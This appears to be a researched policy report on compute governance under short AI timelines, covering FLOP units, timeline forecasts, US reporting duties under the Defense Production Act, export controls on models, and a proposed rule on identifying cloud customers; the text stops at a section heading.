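# Compute governance under short AI timelines: measures that could be deployed within a few years

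## What compute governance is and what short timelines rule out

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it uses. "Compute" means both the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. A government can restrict who may buy the chips, ask cloud companies who rents them, or require developers to report their largest projects. Interest in the idea comes from the role compute has played in AI progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) estimates that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. In many areas of AI, a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows.

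Compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI because chips are physical goods. Data and algorithms are easily copied, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next. Compute is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of specialized chips, usually in one place, and draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller or a government can keep chips from a particular buyer. It is also quantifiable because a chip performs a known number of operations per second and an auditor can count chips. All three properties are stronger because very few firms design advanced chips, make them, or build the machines that make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that, as of 2023, TSMC of Taiwan dominated the most advanced chip manufacturing, with Samsung and Intel the only other players. Rules that bind a handful of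 companies therefore reach most of the world's supply.

Heim and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility (knowing who trains and runs compute-heavy systems), allocation (steering chips toward some projects and away from others) and enforcement (responding when someone breaks a rule). They concede to sceptics that better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given ability, and that some highly capable models need relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took, and a rule strict enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models of the same size. They reply that the most capable models at any given time will still come from the few developers with the most chips, as long as adding compute keeps making models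 more capable. This reply works for risks that appear first at the frontier, but much less well for an ability that is still dangerous once it requires little compute.

### Units and a worked example

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a processor built for AI work in data centers, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilization of 40% is a reasonable assumption.

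How long, then, does a run of 10^26 FLOP take?

- One H100 at 40% of peak performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
- Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, that makes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.
- Dividing 10^26 by this daily figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days.
- A cluster of 100,000 H100s gets through 2.9 million chip-days in about 29 days.

The result is moderately sensitive to the assumptions. At 30% utilization, the same cluster would need 39 days. The number of chips matters more, since a developer with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach the same total.

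A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP for a single model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold in just under three days.

Two further units describe hardware. US export rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays about the same. The second unit, the H100-equivalent, expresses a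 mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same processing power. Forty thousand chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, count as 100,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the run above in the same 29 days at the same utilization.

### How much time there is

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the author with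 the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The evidence that moved them most was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit evaluator examined one leading developer from the inside. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that this doubling implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so if software alone is to double the pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before.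 Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need chips as well as people. If chips and labor matter about equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speedup of roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

Outsiders cannot check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, even on its most aggressive settings, and they could not say with confidence why it had missed. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

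*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a far more cautious forecast, based on a survey run between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every professional occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median year among superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, was 2047.

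Differences of definition explain only part of the gap. The forecasters also disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability. Automating research at one company could well come years before automating every office job. But the AI Futures Project's second forecast covers virtually all tasks and sets the bar at top experts, above the 90th percentile, and it still gives a 35–65% chance of reaching that bar before 2028.

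The panel answered six months before METR's report, and its record on nearer questions is a reason to discount the later dates. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts were closer but still too slow. This evidence doesn't establish 2027 as the right date, but it does make 2050 a poor one to plan around.

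Hardware lead times are long compared with these dates. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a feature that counts operations on the chip itself, and that it would take 4 more years before enough of the chips in use had it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Work that began in December 2026 would produce its first chips in mid-2028 at the earliest and reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. For wide coverage by the end of 2027, chip firms would have had to start between late 2019 and mid-2022.

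The four-year estimate for replacing old chips is less certain than the estimate for development time. The stock of AI chips is growing, and if it doubled every year, chips less than two years old would make up three quarters of it. The remaining quarter could still be used for a lot of training, since 100,000 H100s are enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. Development alone would also take until after 2027. If the median expert is right, however, redesigned chips would be everywhere more than fifteen years before they were needed. A government that gives some weight to both forecasts has reason to start the chip work now, but it also needs other measures for the years before the redesigned chips are in wide use.

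Fast progress also affects how well compute governance works, in two opposing ways. If algorithms improve two or three times as fast as they used to, a fixed FLOP threshold goes out of date that much sooner, because developers reach the same ability with less compute. But Davidson (2026) agrees in *Updates from METR report* that timelines have become shorter and still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back progress after AI has automated AI research. In that case, control over chips would matter more than it does today.

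### What is ready now

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 mechanisms and rated each for technical readiness. The table gives a selection.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing and usage records; coarse monitoring of power use; reporting of large training runs; on-site inspection; export controls |
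| Near-term | Engineering remains, but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; software that checks where a chip is; a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, with no working prototype | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear path | Training runs that start only when several parties give cryptographic approval |

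The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without input from an expert panel, and they are inconsistent in places. Ansari lists customer checks as near-term in the summary table but elsewhere counts them among the tools that governments can already deploy. The ratings also consider only technology. On-site inspection gets the top rating because it faces no technical obstacle, but a rival state would still have to let inspectors into its data centers. In some cases, the hardware exists but is not secure. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and whoever controls the firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) can access them.

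The mechanisms in the first row, and some in the second, suit a government that regulates companies on its own territory. A full verification regime would let two states that distrust each other check each other's training runs, but most of the mechanisms it needs are in the third and fourth rows. Short timelines rule out waiting for those mechanisms and leave the quick measures, meaning ones that need no new chip design and could operate within about two years.

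### Four questions for any quick measure

The quick measures have little in common apart from their speed, and four questions make it possible to compare them.

An overseer could learn from a data center's operator how many chips a customer uses, of which type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through. This is often enough to tell training from everyday use, since a model that serves customers needs constant traffic, while a model in training mostly reads data stored nearby. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

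A duty on cloud companies does not cover a developer that owns its chips, and a national law does not cover providers abroad. Customers can also split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among four cloud companies, so that each sees only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardest gap to close is hidden capacity, meaning AI chips whose location or owner the enforcers do not know.

If a measure needs no new chip design, how soon it could work depends on law and administration: whether an agency already has the power it needs, how long it takes to write a rule, whether companies keep the right records, and who will read them.

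Finally, measures differ in whether they let anyone stop an activity. Cloud companies already suspend accounts and refuse customers, so a rule that works through them can cut off a user's access. A reporting duty can lead to a halt only if some official also has the power to order one and receives the report in time. With 100,000 H100s, a developer could start and finish a 10^26 FLOP run between two quarterly reports.

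## The 2023 US order to report training runs, and the powers a president still has

The United States has already tried a federal duty to report large training runs. President Biden created it on October 30, 2023, with *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters.

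The developers in question were companies building, or showing an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could, for example, help non-experts make biological weapons, automate serious cyberattacks or evade human control. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

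- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company did about them.

Cluster owners had to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

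Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used compute as a stand-in for danger until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The right-hand column below converts the thresholds into H100s, assuming 40% utilization for the two training runs.

| What had to be reported | Threshold | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training | 100,000 H100s for 29 days |
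| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | 1,000 H100s for 3 days |
| A cluster | A peak of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 100,000 H100s |

The cluster figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Biden's order did not specify a bit length, and at the H100's 8-bit speed, 50,000 chips would be enough to reach the order's cluster threshold.

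The duty to report a training run applied to whoever trained the model, so a developer that split a run among four cloud providers still had to report it. Rules on cloud companies can miss a run split this way. Officials could also compare the reports of training runs with the reports of clusters, since a declared run has to take place on some cluster. But a developer with 40,000 H100s was below the cluster threshold at either bit length and could still finish a 10^26-operation run in about 72 days, so the government depended on that developer to report the run.

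### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. It sent the survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. Boak (2024) reported the new duty three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

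In September 2024, BIS proposed to make the survey a recurring requirement. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require a company to email BIS each quarter if it had passed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and 7 days to clarify an answer. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

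Each notice covers plans for the next six months, so a run planned by early April for the summer would appear in the April 15 notice. But if a developer with 100,000 H100s decided on April 16 to start a run at once, the run would finish in mid-May. BIS would first hear of it on July 15 and might not receive the detailed answers until mid-August, three months after training ended.

BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required all the machines to be in one data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster across neighboring buildings joined by fast links. It specified that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting the pair as one. Biological models would get a separate survey. The rule covered anyone in the United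 States and any company organized under US law, including its foreign branches. As written, it appears to leave out subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

The reporting burden was small. BIS estimated that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

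Little is known about what the companies reported. BIS confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such answers unless the president finds that keeping them secret would harm the national defense. According to the proposed rule, the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the first reports were probably more about plans, security and test results than about finished runs above the threshold. BIS's range of zero to 15 companies is surprisingly wide given that it had sent its survey more than seven months earlier, though it may have kept the range vague to protect confidential answers.

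Comments on the rule closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Trump rescinded Biden's order the same day (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

### What a president can still use

Rescinding the order removed the instruction to collect reports but left the underlying laws in place. In September 2026, Trump said the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warned nobody had tested these tools against frontier models.

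Bullock et al. (2024) give the fullest survey of these laws in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They rated the Defense Production Act, export regulations, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law as the most promising. The hardest case for compute governance is a US developer that trains a model in the United States on its own chips.

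| Power | Could it make that developer report a run? | Speed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act surveys | Yes, as part of a study of the defense industrial base | 88 days from order to survey | In use, but the law expires in December unless Congress renews it |
| Defense Production Act allocation | No, but it might redirect chips or cloud capacity | Days or weeks in principle | Same expiry date; untested on AI |
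| Emergency economic powers | Only if a foreign party has an interest in the transaction | 90 days to propose a rule in 2023 | Available, but courts read them more narrowly |
| Export Control Reform Act | Only as a condition of a license to export | Hours | In force; used against AI models in June 2026 |
| Rules on foreign technology supply chains | Only if a foreign adversary is involved | Five years from order to first ban | In force |
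| Procurement conditions | Only if the developer sells to the government | Days to six months | In use |
| Mandatory energy surveys | No, they would show only electricity use | Weeks, until a court stepped in | Available |

#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for the national defense. Biden's order based its reporting requirement on Title VII of the act, which lets the government demand reports, issue subpoenas, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore had the legal means to check what developers told it, although its proposed rule relied on written questions.

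Title I is far more coercive. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers within it. The first, which the government uses regularly, makes suppliers fill its orders before others. The second lets a president force companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. During the Korean War, officials rationed aluminum and copper this way. Read literally, the text would let a president steer chips or cloud capacity away from a project, which no reporting rule can do. But the government has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, except for medical supplies during the pandemic, and nobody knows how a court would treat its use to hold back a training run.

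Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nearly tested the limits of the Defense Production Act in February 2026, when he threatened to invoke it unless Anthropic dropped its contractual ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible claim to the existing model on new terms, because the act's allocation language is so broad. An order to retrain the model would have been harder to defend, since the act does not clearly authorize the government to demand a product that a company does not make. An order to stop training is in some ways even further from the act's text, because it does not require the company to supply a product.

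Most of the law, including the survey power, also has an expiry date. In December 2025 Congress extended it only to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Phillips reported that by mid-September the date had moved to December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to rewrite the act, which was before Congress in August.

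Another lapse is a real possibility. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two in the last 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the second lapse, though orders under existing contracts could arguably continue. By the same reasoning, BIS could not begin a new survey of AI developers during a lapse.

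#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate or block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Biden relied on it for the parts of section 4.2 about foreign customers of US cloud companies, using an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The Commerce Department still had to write a rule, but it could start on a proposal at once because the emergency already existed.

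Bullock et al. rated this power as promising in 2024, but the legal case for using it has since weakened. In early 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same act. Rozenshtein explains that the Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges distrust claims to vast power based on ambiguous text. The ruling does not settle whether a president can use the act to make cloud companies keep records of their foreign customers, which is a much smaller claim to power than taxing the country's imports. But it makes any attempt to extend the act to purely domestic training much riskier. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) think courts would reject using the act to force US companies to submit their models for government review.

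An amendment to the act also bars the president from using it to control "informational materials", and companies could argue that a model or its output falls under that term.

#### Export controls

Of these laws, the Export Control Reform Act lets the government act fastest. It authorizes the export regulations that BIS administers, and BIS can tell a single company by confidential letter that it needs a license. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license, weeks before BIS published a general rule. The legal basis for this use is strong because chips are physical goods that cross a border.

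On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department tried the same tool on finished models. Its letter to Anthropic barred foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. They were unavailable for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

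The legal theory was much weaker than in the chip cases. Under the regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code, and that BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the same regulations weaken that argument, because they do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

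A legal-technology company sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the restrictions a week later, before a court could settle the question. The letter also did not restrict training, except by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from access to the two models. BIS could not have used this theory to learn of a training run in progress, let alone one by a company that exports nothing. Network access remains a difficult area for export law, and the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies addresses part of it.

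#### Supply chains, contracts and energy surveys

The Commerce Department can block technology from companies tied to a foreign adversary under supply chain rules that date from Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued in 2019. Its first ban on a company's products, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, came in June 2024, five years after the order. The rules might cover Chinese hardware in a US data center. The Harvard Law Review essay finds them a poor basis for controlling what US companies offer abroad, because Trump designed them for imports and they rest on the same emergency powers act, with the same limits.

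Procurement conditions avoid most questions of authority, since a buyer can choose its terms. In January 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. An agency could ask for reports of large training runs in the same way. But this power only works on companies that want government business. AP reported that Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms even though he had threatened to end its contract. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). Less than four months later, Anthropic had models on the market that the government considered powerful enough to restrict.

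The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, can require companies to report their energy use. In early 2024, it used an emergency procedure to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose buildings resemble data centers. Miners sued, a federal judge in Texas halted the survey within weeks, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers and start again with a normal comment period. The setback had more to do with the emergency procedure than with the agency's authority, so a survey of data centers that followed the normal steps would have a better chance of surviving a lawsuit. However, it would take months longer and would measure electricity use rather than training.

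### Does the Defense Production Act cover routine AI reporting?

Of these laws, only the Defense Production Act gives a president a direct way to obtain reports on domestic training runs, so the dispute over its scope matters a great deal. No court ruled on Biden's order before Trump rescinded it.

In the proposed rule, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore needs to know, it said, who is building such models, whether the models work reliably, whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them, and which of their dangerous abilities an enemy might use against the country. The act expressly allows studies of whether industry can support the national defense, and it defines national defense to include homeland security and "any directly related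 activity".

Others think the law suits AI well. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls it one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. BIS often surveys industry. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would question about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry. A survey of 15 AI companies looks modest by comparison.

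Critics object to how far this reasoning could go. In the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy, under an ever wider idea of national defense. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls on Congress to reconsider the law for similar reasons. The armed forces buy something from almost every industry, so an argument based on military use could be extended to almost any of them.

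Ball and Frazier argue more narrowly that Title VII's provisions help officials administer the rest of the act, and that its power to collect information is mainly for finding weak points in supply chains. They see no clear basis in it for requiring that a model be vetted when the model has little connection to a specific defense program.

Ball and Frazier's argument is about compulsory testing, and it is weaker against compulsory reporting. Biden's order did not require developers to hand over a model or wait for approval. The act explicitly covers demands for reports and records, and even Ball and Frazier accept that officials may use the act to assess the capabilities of domestic industry. A single survey asking who has large clusters and what they plan to train looks fairly safe legally.

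The standing rule was more open to legal challenge. BIS says its usual industry surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. The AI rule would have had no end date, and BIS would have used it to ask whether a model could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon. BIS could link those questions to defense, but less directly, and a judge who distrusts broad claims of agency power might have struck them down. The facts most useful to compute governance, such as the size of a training run, its dates and the location of the chips, are also the easiest to defend as industrial information. A future administration worried about a lawsuit could ask for only those facts.

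### Fast to start and easy to undo

In the 88 days that BIS needed for its first survey, a developer with 100,000 H100s could complete three 10^26 runs in a row. A second attempt should go faster because BIS has already worked out definitions and a list of questions, and for the proposed rule it planned to rely on a clearance it already held for industry surveys. It might not need a new presidential order, because its authority to run such surveys comes from an earlier one, Executive Order 13603. The main remaining obstacle is therefore political will, at least while the act remains in force.

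Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The order covers models based on their capabilities, so officials may learn of one only after most of its training is over. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing, and according to Just Security, it could not lawfully have imposed any because it cites no specific statute. On September 29, the White House announced another order and an accord with industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

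Government pressure can still make a voluntary scheme effective. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls had made the framework voluntary in name only. Companies may well give a government that applies such pressure more than the law requires. But Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so outsiders cannot tell what companies have promised, and a later president could drop the framework without telling anyone.

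Biden's reporting duty was easier to inspect but no harder to remove. A final rule would have given it some protection, since an agency usually has to take public comment again before withdrawing one. BIS had 101 days between the close of comments and the change of president, and did not finish the rule in time. If BIS had proposed the rule in January 2024, alongside the survey, the survey could have supplied reports at once while the rule was on course to be final before the election.

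## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers

When Biden left office, BIS had not finished a second AI rule, which would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. Banks already work under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a seller to identify its customers and to keep or report that information. Putting such a duty on cloud companies is attractive because they can also cut a customer off.

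### From hackers to AI training

The plan began as a measure against hacking. In 2020 it emerged that hackers linked to Russia had broken into the networks of the US and allied governments, partly by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The industry pushed back, and the work stalled early in Biden's term (Allison and Triolo, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024).

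Export controls then gave the plan a new purpose. Chinese companies could no longer buy Nvidia's most advanced chips but could still rent them through the cloud. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks designed for AI. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it is renting out, so it can easily work out how many operations a customer has bought. The checks would apply above a threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

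The checks would cover the company, its directors, its owners and, in general terms, what it planned to use the compute for. Providers would report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile, such as being on a US trade blacklist, having unclear funding, or asking for far more compute than current leading models need.

A threshold on the compute a customer rents differs from a threshold on the compute used to train a model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment and start again. A customer that rents enough compute for 10^26 operations may therefore end up with a model trained on only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations.

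### How the proposed rule would work

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), published on January 29, covers any US person who offers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. This includes free trials and servers reserved for a single customer. Each provider would need a written Customer Identification Program suited to its size and risks.

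If a company in Singapore wanted to rent 100,000 H100s from a US provider, the provider would first have to determine whether the company and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rule would not apply to the account, though the provider would have to make reasonable efforts to verify this. A Delaware company controlled by someone in Shanghai would not be exempt.

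The Singapore company does not qualify either. Before opening the account, the provider has to collect:

- its name, address and country of incorporation, and the names of its beneficial owners;
- its means of payment, down to the address of a cryptocurrency wallet;
- its email address and phone number, and the places from which it will use the service.

The provider also records the IP addresses the customer logs in from, with dates and times. It verifies the customer's identity with documents, by other methods, or both, and must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If it cannot, it follows its written program, which specifies whether to refuse the account, close it, or allow limited use while the provider keeps trying. The provider keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

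The company might instead buy US cloud capacity through a foreign reseller, which would have to run the same checks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government would have no direct means of enforcing this, so the US provider would bear the burden. If the Commerce Department asked for the reseller's written program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If the provider knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

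Once a year, the provider certifies its own customer identification program and those of its resellers. It reports its number of customers, its foreign resellers, and the tools it uses to detect malicious activity and large training runs. It also reports how many foreign customers remain unverified and when it will cut them off. The department can then assess the provider's compliance or request an audit. If a provider has a good program for preventing abuse, the department can exempt it from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs.

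#### Reports of training runs

A provider would have to report any transaction that it knows could lead to a foreign person training a large model with possible malicious cyber uses. Those uses range from finding software vulnerabilities to generating disinformation, so almost any capable general-purpose model could qualify. The proposal contains no compute threshold. BIS would instead specify which models counted by setting technical conditions in separate guidance, which it had yet to publish.

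According to examples BIS gave, the duty would cover an investment in a foreign company made partly in cloud credits, if the investor had reason to believe that the company would use the credits to train such a model. It would also cover a training run that did not meet the technical conditions at first but later looked likely to.

The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, how the model's weights are secured, and any serious breach in the previous four years. Providers can see how much compute a customer uses, but Allison and Triolo expected them to rely on the customer for sensitive details such as past breaches.

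The provider has 15 days to file its report. If the Singapore company signed its contract and began a 10^26-operation run on the same day, the report could arrive about halfway through the 29 days of training. If it rented through a foreign reseller, BIS might not receive the report until day 30, after the run had finished. BIS would often get more warning, because customers have to arrange access to so many chips in advance and the filing period can start when the contract is signed. Either way, BIS would find out much sooner than it would from the quarterly notices it proposed for developers.

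A provider that broke the rule could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Renting 100,000 H100s for 29 days at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $139 million, so the maximum penalty for that transaction would be about $278 million. But banking history suggests that large penalties achieve little until regulators impose them, so a measure meant to work within two years needs enforcement from the start. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

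#### Special measures

The commerce secretary could use "special measures" to bar US providers from opening or keeping accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country, or to set conditions on those accounts. To act against a person, the secretary would need reasonable grounds to find that the person had a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering them for that purpose. To act against a country, the secretary would need to find a significant number of such people there. The secretary would also have to consult other departments and the director of national intelligence, consider the harm to legitimate business, and explain the decision in writing.

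A ban under the proposed rule is a poor way to stop a training run. The grounds for a ban are misuse of cloud services, and training a very large model is not in itself misuse. Providers would also have 180 days to comply, enough time for six consecutive 10^26-operation runs on 100,000 H100s. Since a determination expires after 365 days unless the secretary extends it, a ban might bind providers for only 185 days. BIS could also review a transaction under the supply chain rules it used against Kaspersky, but it has been slow to use them.

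### How the rule differs from the 2023 scheme

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets checked | US and foreign customers using very large amounts of compute | All foreign customers, however small |
| Compute threshold | About the level of GPT-4, with regular reviews | None for identity checks; separate guidance for training reports |
| What the government learns | Which customers fit a high-risk profile | How each provider runs its checks, and which foreign customers are training large models |
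| Power to stop a customer | An order to pause or end service to a customer that violates the scheme | A ban based on cyber misuse, binding after 180 days |
| Developers using their own chips | A possible extension | Not covered |

The rule's breadth makes sense for its original purpose, since a hacker may need only a few rented servers. It is poorly suited to AI, because providers would have to identify a foreign student renting one small machine but could rent 100,000 H100s to a US developer without reporting anything. Egan and Heim had suggested combining light checks on everyone under the 2021 order with thorough checks above the threshold. The training reports add something like those thorough checks, but only for foreigners.

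### An unfinished rule and a weaker bill

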